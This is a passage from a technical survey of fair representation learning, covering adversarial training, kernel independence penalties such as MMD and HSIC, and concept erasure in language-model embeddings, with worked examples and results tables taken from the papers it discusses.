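### One training step

Training the adversary to its optimum after every change to the encoder would be too slow, so the networks learn together. A common method is gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015 for adapting a classifier to data from a new source. One step runs as follows:

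1. The encoder turns a batch of records into representations. The predictor computes its loss on y, and the adversary computes its loss on c.
2. The predictor and the adversary each adjust their weights to reduce their own loss.
3. The adversary's gradient passes back towards the encoder through a reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ. In the forward direction this layer leaves z unchanged.
4. The encoder adds the reversed gradient to the predictor's gradient and takes a step, which lowers the task loss and raises the adversary's.

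In a simple example, two people have one-dimensional representations, z = 1 for the member of group 1 and z = −1 for the member of group 0. The adversary computes the probability of group 1 as 1/(1 + exp(−az)), with a = 1, so it assigns each person's true group a probability of 73%. The adversary increases a to lower its loss. Its loss would also fall if the two representations moved further apart, but the reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient with respect to z, so the encoder moves them closer together.

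The size of the gradient depends on how well the adversary predicts. With a = 1, the gradient on each z has size 0.27. With a = 10, the adversary predicts both answers with near certainty, and the gradient shrinks to about 0.0005. With a = 0, its predictions are no better than chance, and the gradient is zero. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, call this the key issue in training, because the encoder gets weak gradients when the adversary is too competent and uninformative ones when it is too incompetent. They found that it sometimes helped to skip the adversary's update when its accuracy was above a threshold such as 90%, and to skip the encoder's update when the adversary's accuracy was below a threshold such as 60%.

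Edwards and Storkey update the adversary and the other networks on alternate batches. Xie and colleagues use gradient reversal because earlier work had found it easier to optimise.

### The first adversarial encoders

Edwards and Storkey's loss is a weighted sum of the squared error in reconstructing x, the error in predicting y, and the adversary's success in predicting c. They compared their method with the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues on Adult and on US hospital records of about 100,000 diabetes patients, with race as c. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each of five data splits, and scored models by accuracy minus t times the parity gap, for values of t from 0 to 3. The adversarial encoder had the higher average score at every t on both datasets, and the difference was significant for most of the range.

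They also used an adversary to remove text from photographs of faces. Some training photographs had text and others didn't, but no face appeared both with and without it. The adversary predicted whether a reconstructed image still contained text. The results looked plausible but showed artefacts when enlarged.

In this design the decoder receives only z, so if c affects x, reconstruction rewards the encoder for keeping c while the adversary penalises it. Wang and colleagues remove this conflict by giving c to the decoder. Their model combines the two schools by adding an adversary to a conditional autoencoder. They added the adversary because, without it, z often remained significantly correlated with c. They also tried a heavier compression term, but warn that it penalises harmless information too.

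### Tying the adversary to a fairness criterion

Madras and colleagues replace the log loss with a score that directly limits unfair decisions. Their method is called LAFTR, for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations. For a binary c and an adversary h that outputs 0 or 1, the score is

P(h=0|c=0) + P(h=1|c=1) − 1

The adversary's score is its accuracy in one group plus its accuracy in the other, minus one. Suppose a bank has a decision rule based on z with a parity gap of d. The adversary could score exactly d by copying the bank's rule or its opposite. The best adversary scores at least d, so no decision rule based on z can have a parity gap larger than the best adversary's score. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives y, and its score is the sum of the same quantity for y = 0 and y = 1. During training, the adversary h outputs a number between 0 and 1 so that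 gradients exist.

Their argument against log loss concerns unequal groups. In their example, z is a single bit and group 1 makes up 5% of people:

| | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| z = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

An adversary trained with log loss assigns group 1 a probability of 3% when z = 0 and 40% when z = 1. Both probabilities round to a prediction of group 0, so the adversary appears to have found nothing. An adversary that predicts group 1 when z = 1 and group 0 when z = 0 scores 0.368, so a user could produce a parity gap of 37 points. The log loss does reflect some leakage, because the two probabilities differ, but the mutual information is only 0.046 bits. It would be 0.166 bits if the groups were equal in size and had the same rates of z = 1. Mutual information averages over the population, so a penalty on it protects a small minority less.

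On the Adult dataset, the adversary designed for a given fairness criterion tended to give the best accuracy when violations of that criterion were small. The improvements were uneven elsewhere, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

"Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations" (LAFTR) also tests whether protection carries over to new tasks. An encoder was trained on the Heritage Health data without the labels for ten medical conditions, with age above or below 70 as the sensitive attribute c. The encoder was then frozen, and an ordinary classifier was fitted for each condition. Violations of equalised odds were on average about 20% smaller than with classifiers trained on the raw data, and LAFTR was the fairest of five methods on seven of the ten tasks. When a network was instead regularised for fairness on its original task, that fairness did not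 carry over to the new tasks.

### An adversary that receives only the prediction

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, attach the adversary to the predictor's output instead of to z. For parity it receives the predicted probability of y, and for equalised odds it also receives the true y. The predictor's weights W then follow the gradient

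∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α ∇L_A

where L_P is the predictor's loss, L_A is the adversary's loss, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The middle term removes the part of the predictor's step that lies along the adversary's gradient. Take ∇L_P = (3, 1), ∇L_A = (1, 0) and α = 1. Plain gradient reversal gives (2, 1), and descending along it still lowers the adversary's loss. With the projection the result is (−1, 1), and descending along it raises the adversary's loss.

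Zhang and colleagues prove that if the adversary is optimal and its loss is still no lower than H(c), the entropy of c, then predictions are independent of c. To prove that training reaches such a point, they also assume that training converges and that the loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. They acknowledge that neural networks usually violate these assumptions.

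On the Adult dataset, adversarial training for equalised odds between women and men reduced overall accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%. The false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The false negative rate fell from 44.9% to 44.6% for women and rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. Neither remaining difference between women and men was statistically significant. The gap in false negative rates narrowed almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men. Training at first got stuck in local minima, and avoiding them required increasing α over time while reducing the step size. The paper describes the method as "hard to get right and often touchy".

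This design protects one predictor but does not stop z from revealing c, so it suits a bank correcting its own model better than a regulator releasing data. In the transfer test, Madras and colleagues included a similar adversary that received only the prediction and the label. The representations trained against it were about as unfair on new tasks as those of the regularised network. Madras and colleagues also show that, when the adversary receives only a binary decision, using an optimal one is equivalent to adding the parity or equalised odds gap to the loss, which requires no second network.

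### Protecting the useful information

Song and colleagues give the most substantial theoretical argument for an adversary. Both terms of their objective are intractable: the useful information I(x;z|c), which they maximise, and the leakage I(z;c), which they limit. They replace these terms with the help of three lemmas. The first rearranges the decoder inequality behind the direct penalty:

I(x;z|c) ≥ E[log p(x|z,c)] + H(x|c)

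The second lemma gives an upper bound on leakage without an adversary. Their encoder receives both x and c, so the bound is

I(z;c) ≤ I(z;x,c) ≤ C₁ = E KL[q(z|x,c) ‖ p(z)]

where p(z) is a fixed prior. This holds for any encoder. But the middle quantity splits into I(z;c) + I(x;z|c), so a limit on C₁ restricts the useful information as much as the leakage. In the example of the two coins c and u, an encoder that keeps only u has no leakage, yet its C₁ is at least 1 bit. A limit of half a bit would exclude it.

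The third lemma avoids this cost by working with the distribution of c:

I(z;c) = E KL[q(c|z) ‖ p(c)] − KL[q(c) ‖ p(c)]

Here p(c) is any fixed distribution, and the last term vanishes if p(c) matches the observed frequencies. The unknown q(c|z) is what an adversary learns. Replacing it with r(c|z) gives the computable quantity

C₂ = E[log r(c|z) − log p(c)]

Song and colleagues show in a corollary that if the adversary's average divergence from q(c|z) is at most ℓ, then I(z;c) ≤ C₂ + ℓ. ℓ is zero for an optimal adversary but otherwise unknown, so they recommend C₁ to users who value a true guarantee over informative representations.

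Combining the three lemmas makes the advantage of C₂ clearer. With weights λ₁ and λ₂ on C₁ and C₂, the training loss equals

(λ₁ − 1) I(x;z|c) + (λ₁ + λ₂) I(z;c)

plus a constant and the approximation errors. If λ₁ is below 1, the loss rewards useful information, and λ₂ can raise the penalty on leakage without reducing the reward. Raising λ₁ instead reduces the reward, and above 1 turns it into a penalty.

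This is a strong argument against C₁ alone, but a weaker one against Moyer and colleagues' bound, which is in effect C₁ minus the first lemma's lower bound on useful information. Their bound therefore adds weight to reconstruction as well as compression, so it does not penalise useful information when the decoder is good. Song and colleagues did not test this bound. Against it, the case for an adversary depends on whether c is easier to predict from z than x is to reconstruct.

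### Earlier methods as special cases

Song and colleagues show that four earlier methods approximately minimise the same loss, each with fixed weights:

| Method | Weight on C₁ | Weight on C₂ or its substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Zemel and colleagues | 0 | Fairness weight ÷ reconstruction weight |
| Edwards and Storkey | 0 | Adversary weight ÷ reconstruction weight |
| Madras and colleagues | 0 | Adversary weight ÷ reconstruction weight |
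| Louizos and colleagues | 1 | Weight of the discrepancy penalty |

The match is approximate because the methods measure dependence differently, although all their measures are zero when z and c are independent. The match also leaves out the error in predicting y. The formula above shows that when the weight is 1, as in the last row, the loss does not depend on the amount of useful information.

Instead of searching over fixed weights, Song and colleagues learn them during training by solving

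max over λ ≥ 0, min over encoder and decoder, max over r: −E[log p(x|z,c)] + λ₁(C₁ − ε₁) + λ₂(C₂ − ε₂)

Gradient ascent raises the weight on C₁ or C₂ when that term exceeds its limit and lowers the weight when the term is below it. This procedure provably has the same optimum as the constrained problem when the optimisation is over all possible distributions. The proof doesn't extend to optimising the weights of a finite network, and a given network may be unable to meet a very small limit.

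In their experiments, one run with learned weights produced more informative representations than the best of 25 runs with fixed weights that met the same limit. How often the adversary trained had little effect on the results. On Adult, with a limit of 0.10 on C₂, estimated leakage was between 0.06 and 0.10 whether the adversary took 1, 2, 5 or 10 steps per encoder step.

They also compared their framework with LAFTR on Adult. With fixed weights and an added term for predicting y, their method had an accuracy of 0.829 and a parity gap of 0.037, against 0.821 and 0.029 for LAFTR. Each was better on one measure, and they call the two comparable. They then trained a single representation with learned weights for three criteria at once. The third criterion, equal opportunity, requires equal error rates only among people with one of the two labels. Lower values are better:

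| Method | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, all three criteria | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.026 |
| LAFTR, trained for parity | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.027 |
| LAFTR, trained for equalised odds | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| LAFTR, trained for equal opportunity | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.022 |

Each version of LAFTR was best on its own criterion, and the single representation was second on all three. Song and colleagues used logistic regression as the final classifier, while LAFTR used a small neural network. The comparison supports learning the weights, but it cannot show whether the adversary was necessary because both methods contain one.

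### Practical advantages

When the goal is only to predict y, adversarial training needs an encoder, a predictor and an adversary but no decoder, however complicated x is. Xie and colleagues applied this to machine translation, with the source language as c. Without the adversary, scores on the standard BLEU scale fell by 0.8 points for French to English and 0.5 for German to English. The adversary still had to be powerful enough for the data. Simple feedforward adversaries failed, and only a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, worked.

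An adversary can also predict almost any type of attribute. Song and colleagues combined nine age bands and two genders into 18 groups in the Heritage Health data. Comparing every pair of these groups would take 153 comparisons. For a continuous c, the adversary becomes a regression model. Zhang and colleagues used one to reduce gender stereotypes in word analogies, where c was a word's position along a gender direction. This flexibility is an advantage over pairwise measures such as maximum mean discrepancy, but not over the penalty of Moyer and colleagues, whose decoder can also take any c as input.

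Adversarial training also makes it easy to change the fairness criterion. An adversary that receives both z and y has a minimum loss of H(c|z,y). Training the encoder to maximise that loss minimises I(z;c|y), the quantity that corresponds to equalised odds. The direct penalty could also be conditioned on y, but it would then need a compression term for each label and a decoder that receives y.

### Repairs for weak adversaries

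All these advantages depend on the adversary's strength. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) uses dampening to stabilise the interaction between the encoder and the adversary, and stacking to learn stronger encodings from a restricted class of models. It still warns that a strong adversary may recover what a weak one missed, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength.

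Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) use several adversaries at once in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*. Adversaries that differ only in their random starting weights tend to learn the same thing, so Han and colleagues penalise overlap between the adversaries' hidden layers. The task was to classify the sentiment of tweets, with c indicating whether a tweet resembled African American or Standard American English. In the training data, 80% of tweets followed a racial stereotype that one group is happy and the other sad, while the test data were balanced.

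| Training | Accuracy on y (%) | True positive rate gap (points) | True negative rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 |

Adding adversaries alone made little difference, but making them diverse reduced both gaps. Accuracy rose because the racial shortcut in the training data didn't help on the balanced test data. Diverse adversaries improved decisions much more than they removed information about c from the representation. A linear classifier could still predict c from the representation with about 85% accuracy in every row.

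Entropy-based methods train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output, which makes its predictions uncertain, instead of maximising its loss. An encoder can raise the loss by making the adversary confidently wrong. If the adversary labels most women as men and most men as women, its loss is high, but anyone can recover gender by reversing the labels. The two aims differ only when the adversary is imperfect, because with an optimal adversary both the loss and the entropy equal H(c|z).

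Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, refine this for attributes with many values. Their focal entropy separates the values most similar to the true one from the rest, and makes the adversary's output as even as possible within each set. The encoder therefore has to blur the distinctions that are hardest to remove. The encoder also produces a second vector to absorb private information, and the user discards this vector.

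They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes grouped into 20 broader categories, with the class as c and the category as y. Replacing ordinary entropy with focal entropy raised category accuracy from 0.70 to 0.82, while a probe's accuracy on the class stayed at 0.16. This is about the lowest possible at that category accuracy, because each category contains five classes, and picking one at random from a category that is correct 82% of the time gives the right class about 16% of the time. On photographs of celebrities, with identity as c, focal entropy reduced the probe's accuracy from 0.061 to below 0.01, and a probe with about twice the capacity reached only 0.009.

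Klein and Nabi also report leading results on Adult and German, but on both datasets they counted every value of c as similar, which makes focal entropy the same as ordinary entropy. These results are therefore not evidence for focal entropy. Any gain must come from other parts of the method or from differences in setup, which are possible because they took the competing figures from earlier papers.

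### A guarantee with a confidence level

Luo and colleagues use an adversary to check a finished encoder as well as to train it. The user chooses a maximum parity gap ε and a permitted failure probability δ. The method, called FRG, then works in three stages:

1. It trains a candidate encoder on one part of the data, using a conditional autoencoder and a penalty based on an adversary's estimated parity gap.
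2. It freezes the encoder and trains a separate adversary to predict c from z.
3. It applies that adversary to data held back from both earlier stages, and computes an upper confidence limit on the adversary's parity gap. If the limit is at most ε, it releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

In the third stage, FRG pairs people from the two groups and averages the differences between the adversary's predictions for them. With 1,000 pairs, δ = 0.1 and each prediction about equally likely to go either way, the margin of error is about 0.037. An encoder would then need a measured gap of about 0.043 or less to pass at ε = 0.08. FRG tests only one candidate, because repeated attempts would eventually let an unfair encoder pass by chance.

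On Adult, Heritage Health and a Californian income dataset, FRG kept the gap within the limit in at least 90% of trials, as intended for δ = 0.1, and returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. LAFTR and the method from Song and colleagues met the limits on validation data but often broke them on test data. Luo and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting, which is only a rough check of a 10% failure rate. Even if all 20 succeeded, the true failure rate could be 14%.

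The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The people in the data must be drawn independently from the same population that the encoder will later serve. The averaged differences must be roughly normally distributed, which requires a large sample. The adversary must be optimal, meaning no other classifier can produce a larger parity gap from z. The confidence level accounts only for sampling error, so if the trained adversary finds a gap of 0.03 and a better one could find 0.20, FRG may release the encoder at ε = 0.08 with a stated confidence of 90%, no matter how much data it has. Luo and colleagues considered theoretical upper bounds on the gap that don't need an optimal adversary, but found them too loose to be practical.

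## Other ways to do without an adversary: contrastive estimates, kernel measures and discrete codes

An adversary may underestimate how much z reveals, and a conditional decoder has to model the whole record. Later methods avoid one or both of these problems. Contrastive methods replace reconstruction with a matching task, kernel methods compute dependence directly from samples, and discrete codes make z simple enough for a program to calculate how much information it contains.

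### Matching instead of reconstructing

Gupta and colleagues use the same decomposition as Moyer and colleagues, I(z;c) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|c). They bound I(z;x) from above by the divergence from a Gaussian prior. They need a lower bound on I(z;x|c), because that term is subtracted and the result must be an upper bound on I(z;c).

Their lower bound comes from a matching task. Take one person's record x and a set of M representations, one belonging to that person and the others to people in the same group. A score function f(z,x,c) rates how well each candidate fits x. Then

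I(z;x|c) ≥ E log [ exp f(z,x,c) / ((1/M) Σ exp f(z_j,x,c)) ]

where the sum runs over all M candidates. If f cannot tell the candidates apart, the ratio is 1 and the bound is zero. If f gives the right candidate an overwhelmingly high score, the ratio approaches M and the bound approaches log M. Every candidate has the same value of c, so information about c does not help to find the right one. A conditional decoder removes the incentive to store c in the same way, by already having it.

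Matching is usually easier than reconstruction because a few distinctive features may be enough to pick out the right z, whereas a decoder has to reproduce every column. Matching also requires no assumption about the distribution of x. However, with 64 candidates the bound cannot exceed 6 bits, so any harmless detail beyond that adds to the compression term without an offsetting gain. The candidates must also share a value of c, which is easy to arrange with two genders but hard with a continuous attribute or a very small group.

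Gupta and colleagues found in practice that the two terms needed different weights, so they penalise I(z;x) − λ I(z;x|c), with λ = 2 in their main experiments. The penalty then equals I(z;c) − I(z;x|c), which can be negative even when z reveals c, so it is no longer an upper bound on the leakage. The printed pseudocode also reverses the signs of the compression and matching terms, so the derivation is a better guide for implementation.

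### Predicting the label when it is correlated with c

The full objective of Gupta and colleagues is to maximise

I(y;z|c) − β I(z;c)

Moyer and colleagues had used I(y;z) as the first term. The two choices differ when y and c are correlated, because information about c is then also information about y. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(y;z) = I(y;z|c) + I(z;c) − I(z;c|y)

so a method that maximises I(y;z) partly rewards the leakage that its penalty is supposed to reduce.

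Suppose y and c are fair coin flips that agree 80% of the time. An encoder that outputs c has I(y;z) = 0.278 bits and I(z;c) = 1 bit. Its score under the older objective is 0.278 − β, so releasing c scores higher than releasing nothing whenever β is below 0.278. Under the conditional objective, the same encoder scores −β, which is always worse than releasing nothing. The method computes I(y;z|c) by giving the training predictor both z and c, so the objective rewards only the information about y that z adds to c.

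The conditional term can also reward information that users cannot exploit. Let x and c be independent fair bits and let y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Neither x nor c alone gives any information about y, but together they determine it. The encoder z = x therefore has I(y;z|c) = 1 bit, the maximum, although a bank that receives only z can do no better than guess. If the encoder sees only x, no objective can help. If it also sees c, it could output y itself, which is useful and independent of c. Gupta and colleagues say that optimizing the conditional objective would still give z = x. But z = x and z = y both reach the maximum, so the objective does not distinguish the useless code from the perfect one. They add that x is independent of c in this example, so it hardly needs a fair representation.

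They tested both design choices on Adult, with λ set to 1. When they maximised I(y;z), the parity gap still fell as β rose, but so did accuracy. When they maximised I(y;z|c), the gap dropped sharply with a slight loss of accuracy. This agrees with the argument above, since income and gender are correlated in Adult.

The other experiment compared the matching task with a conditional decoder. The decoder gave high accuracy but also large parity gaps, and only the matching task reached small ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that good reconstruction requires z to preserve most of the data, while matching can rely on a few high-level features. With perfect networks and enough candidates for the matching, both bounds would equal I(z;x|c), so the difference must come from the approximations. The decoder had only one hidden layer of 50 units, and a better one might have narrowed the difference.

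The remaining weight, β, controls the trade-off between accuracy and parity. Gupta and colleagues prove separately that a limit on I(z;c) also limits the parity gap. Changing β doesn't require retraining from scratch. They trained one encoder for 200 epochs, then changed β in small steps and trained for 20 more epochs after each change. This produced 30 points on the trade-off curve in 780 epochs instead of 6,000, with equally good results.

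### Comparing the groups' distributions

Contrastive estimation still needs a trained score function. The Variational Fair Autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues instead adds a formula, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), to the loss of a conditional autoencoder. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) writes it as

‖ average of φ(z) in group 0 − average of φ(z) in group 1 ‖²

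where φ(z) is a list of features computed from z. If φ(z) is z itself, the penalty compares only the groups' means. A longer list could include squares, products and so on. A kernel k(z,z′) gives the inner product of φ(z) and φ(z′) without computing the lists, so they can be infinitely long. Expanding the square gives

average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between the groups

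Suppose that everyone in group 0 has z = 0, while half of group 1 has z = 1 and half has z = −1. Both groups have mean zero, so comparing their means shows no difference. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(z−z′)²), the average kernel value is 1 within group 0, 0.509 within group 1 and 0.368 between the groups, which gives a penalty of 0.77.

MMD is related to adversarial training. It is the square of the largest gap between the groups' average values of any function of z that is smooth in a sense the kernel defines. The function with the largest gap acts as the adversary, but a formula finds it exactly, so there is no second network to train. However, the kernel is fixed in advance. If it is too wide, fine differences between the groups barely change the MMD, and sampling noise may hide them when the sample is limited.

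*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) still uses this combination in its robustness experiments, adding an MMD penalty to an autoencoder with a one-dimensional z to make z independent of the sensitive attribute.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

MMD compares groups, so it needs an extension when c is continuous or has many values. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between any two variables. It uses the fact that z and c are independent exactly when f(z) and g(c) have zero covariance for every pair of functions f and g. HSIC considers only functions that are smooth according to two kernels, and adds up the squared covariances of the successive pairs with the largest covariance.

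Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, give the usual estimate from n people:

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K is an n × n table of the similarities k(z_i,z_j) between people's representations, and L is the corresponding table for their sensitive attributes. H is the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry. Multiplying by H on both sides subtracts row and column averages, so the result is positive when people with similar c also tend to have similar z.

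In an example with four people, two from each group, both kernels equal 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise. If z equals c, every entry of the centred tables is ½ or −½ and the two tables match, so all 16 products are ¼. They sum to 4, and HSIC is 4/16 = 0.25. If each group instead contains one person with z = 0 and one with z = 1, eight products are ¼ and eight are −¼, so HSIC is zero.

When c is binary and its kernel is of this identical-or-not kind, HSIC equals MMD multiplied by 2 P(c=0)² P(c=1)². This factor is 0.125 when the groups are equal in size, but only about 0.0045 when one group makes up 5% of people. For the same difference between the groups' representations, HSIC is therefore about 28 times smaller when one group is that small. Madras and colleagues identified the same weakness in log loss, but it is more severe in HSIC.

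With characteristic kernels, the exact HSIC is zero only under independence, as is mutual information. Under dependence, however, one measure can change while the other stays the same. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham prove this in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* by multiplying z by a small number. This rescaling is reversible, so mutual information stays the same. But it also moves the representations closer together, so a fixed Gaussian kernel gives nearly the same value for every pair and HSIC shrinks towards zero. Two encoders can therefore have the same HSIC and leak different amounts of information.

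A small HSIC value therefore doesn't translate into a limit in bits. An encoder could also lower the penalty just by shrinking its output. To prevent this, both 2026 methods described below scale representations to a standard size before computing HSIC, and set the kernel's width from the typical distance between representations.

The tables K and L also grow with the square of the batch size. For a batch of 16,384 people, one table has about 270 million entries and takes up a gigabyte. Both methods therefore approximate the kernel with a finite list of random features. Such a list could miss a dependence that the full kernel would detect. Simai and colleagues compared the two at equal batch sizes and found that the difference between task accuracy and leakage changed by less than 2 percentage points.

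### Linear erasure in language models

Kernel penalties have become important in concept erasure, which removes an attribute from the representations of a trained model. Here the input x is a vector that a language model produces from a text, and the encoder changes this vector without retraining the model.

The simplest methods are linear. Belrose and colleagues derive the best-known one in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. It makes the covariance between every coordinate of the edited vector and c exactly zero, with the smallest possible average squared change to x. The formula is

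z = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of x. The matrix W rescales the vectors so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. P picks out the directions that covary with c, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a binary attribute, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, there is at most one such direction to remove. If c is known for every text that needs editing, an oracle version can make an even smaller change. It subtracts only the part of x that a linear regression on c predicts, which for two groups means shifting both to a common mean.

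Linear erasure does not require an adversary, since LEACE achieves it with a formula. An earlier method, RLACE, used an adversary. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a game between a linear predictor and a linear transformation of limited rank.

The guarantee, called linear guardedness, is that no linear predictor of c can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as the log loss of logistic regression. Nonlinear probes can still often recover the attribute, as with the two groups that had equal means but different spreads. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even when the means are equal, some linear scores can still be informative about how people rank.

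For example, suppose one coordinate of z is always 0 in group 0, while in group 1 it is 1 for 80% of people and −4 for the other 20%. Both means are zero, so LEACE does not change this coordinate. But a rule that guesses group 1 whenever the coordinate is above 0.5 is right for everyone in group 0 and for 80% of group 1, or 90% overall if the groups are equal in size. A bank that used this rule to decide who gets a loan would have a parity gap of 80 points. LEACE therefore protects against someone who fits a standard linear model, but not against someone who can choose a threshold or use a neural network.

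### Obliviator: erasure in small steps

One way to extend linear erasure is to apply it to the kernel's features instead of to x. Akbari and colleagues object that this protects only against linear predictors of those particular features, and that a user can apply a further nonlinear function. Their method, Obliviator, trains a neural encoder so that no smooth function of its output covaries with c. The encoder minimises

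HSIC(z,c) − τ₁ HSIC(z,x) − τ₂ HSIC(z,x′) − τ₃ HSIC(z,y)

where x′ is the output of the previous round and the weights τ set the value of keeping each kind of information. The last term drops out if the labels y are unavailable.

In each round of Obliviator, a small encoder first trains on this loss for about 25 to 30 steps. An eigenvalue calculation then finds the functions of z that covary most with x, x′ and y, among those that have no covariance with the kernel features of c. The outputs of these functions become the next round's input. The rounds matter because when Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without them, gender accuracy fell at first and then oscillated without reaching chance, whether the encoder had one hidden layer or four.

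They tested it on three text datasets. Bias in Bios contains short biographies, with one of 28 professions as y and gender as c. The two Dial datasets contain tweets, with dialect, a proxy for race, as c. In one, y is the sentiment, and in the other, y is whether the tweet mentions another user. For each encoder, they trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines to predict c and reported the highest accuracy.

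Obliviator brought this accuracy close to the majority rate on all three datasets. The best competing method remained 8 to 12 points above that rate with representations from a frozen BERT, an older language model, and 12 to 14 points above it when BERT was first fine-tuned on the labels. Without profession labels, reducing gender accuracy on frozen BERT from 99.4% to 60% took Obliviator about 160 seconds, and the last few points, from 60% to the majority rate of about 54%, took another 320.

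It was important to use several kinds of probe. After the four-layer encoder had been trained in one go, the neural probes predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. When Akbari and colleagues reduced the dimension of z with their eigenvalue step, the neural probes did as well as the support vector machine. So z had contained information about gender before the reduction, but the neural probes had not learned to use it.

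Akbari and colleagues also varied how strongly race and sentiment were linked in the data. In the 80% condition, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. They then erased race until a probe could predict it with only 55% accuracy:

| Share of one dialect among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after | Parity gap before | Parity gap after |
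|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 0.108 | 0.024 |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 0.227 | 0.060 |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 0.311 | 0.065 |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 0.375 | 0.067 |

Erasure barely reduces accuracy when race and sentiment are unrelated, but reduces it by about 15 points when they are strongly linked. Akbari and colleagues attribute the loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence. Another, more basic reason is that sentiment is itself evidence of race in the skewed data, so no representation can be independent of race in those data and still reveal sentiment fully.

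### A conditional autoencoder with a kernel penalty

Obliviator uses HSIC to preserve information as well as to remove it. Simai and colleagues accept the second use but not the first, because a high HSIC between z and x doesn't guarantee high mutual information. They preserve information by reconstruction, and minimise

‖x − d(z,c)‖² + λ HSIC(z,c)

averaged over the training data, where d is a conditional decoder like the one that Moyer and colleagues used in 2018.

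The two methods penalise leakage differently. Moyer and colleagues' bound becomes loose when the decoder is weak. In the 2026 loss, HSIC measures the dependence on c separately, so a weak decoder loses useful content but does not distort the measure of leakage. The closest predecessor of this loss is the Variational Fair Autoencoder. When c is binary, HSIC is MMD times a constant, so the new loss is essentially the 2015 autoencoder's loss without the random noise and the prior. Simai and colleagues say that their contribution is the analysis of erasure, not a new way to enforce independence.

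They compared the method with Obliviator on Bias in Bios at similar levels of gender leakage. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time.

| Language model | Gender accuracy of the probe | Profession accuracy, conditional autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
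| Llama | about 63% | about 81% | 66% to 74% |

The ranges cover Obliviator with and without profession labels, which the conditional autoencoder never uses. Before erasure, profession accuracy with BERT was about 80%. Reconstruction evidently keeps much more useful content than HSIC does. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method. This makes all the figures somewhat optimistic but is unlikely to explain a 13-point lead on BERT. Erasure on Llama is incomplete, since the probe's accuracy is still 9 points above the majority rate.

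Other tests show that some dependence remains. On the mentions dataset, where guessing would be right 50.1% of the time, a neural probe reached 52.9% but a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%. Simai and colleagues also ran a statistical test of independence on 20 separate samples. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected a dependence on race. With 5,000, it detected one in 13 of the 20 samples for mentions and 10 of the 20 for sentiment, whereas it would do so in about one sample in 20 if z were truly independent of race. The remaining dependence is weak as measured by HSIC, which had fallen by a factor of at least 67 on both datasets.

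The decoder can also swap the attribute, as it did with handwritten digits in 2018. When Simai and colleagues encoded a biography and decoded it with the other gender, a classifier trained on the original vectors assigned the output to the new gender more than 99% of the time.

### What if the rest of the record depends on c?

The theory behind this method assumes that x is made from c and remaining content u, and that u is independent of c. This independence rarely holds in real data. In biographies, for example, profession is content worth keeping, but some professions have many more women than others.

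Simai and colleagues tested the assumption on artificial data. The content u had three coordinates, and c had four equally common values whose dependence on the first coordinate was varied from none to complete. A probe's accuracy on c stayed near 25%, the chance rate, at every setting. The other two coordinates, which were unrelated to c, remained almost perfectly recoverable from z. The first coordinate became gradually harder to recover as its link with c grew, although most of it survived at moderate levels. The error in swapping c rose from 0.011 to 0.206, compared with about 1.5 for leaving the record unchanged.

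So the assumption affects how much content z keeps more than whether z hides c. Even in an extreme case, such as when c is the quartile of the first coordinate, a good representation exists. z can hold a person's position within their quartile, which is independent of c and, together with c, recovers the original value exactly. Someone who has only z cannot compare people across quartiles, as independence from c requires.

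The experiment is favourable to the method in some respects, because only one coordinate was linked to c and there were thousands of examples, each with only 16 numbers. In a language model's vectors, the link with c may be spread over hundreds of directions.

### Codes made of bits

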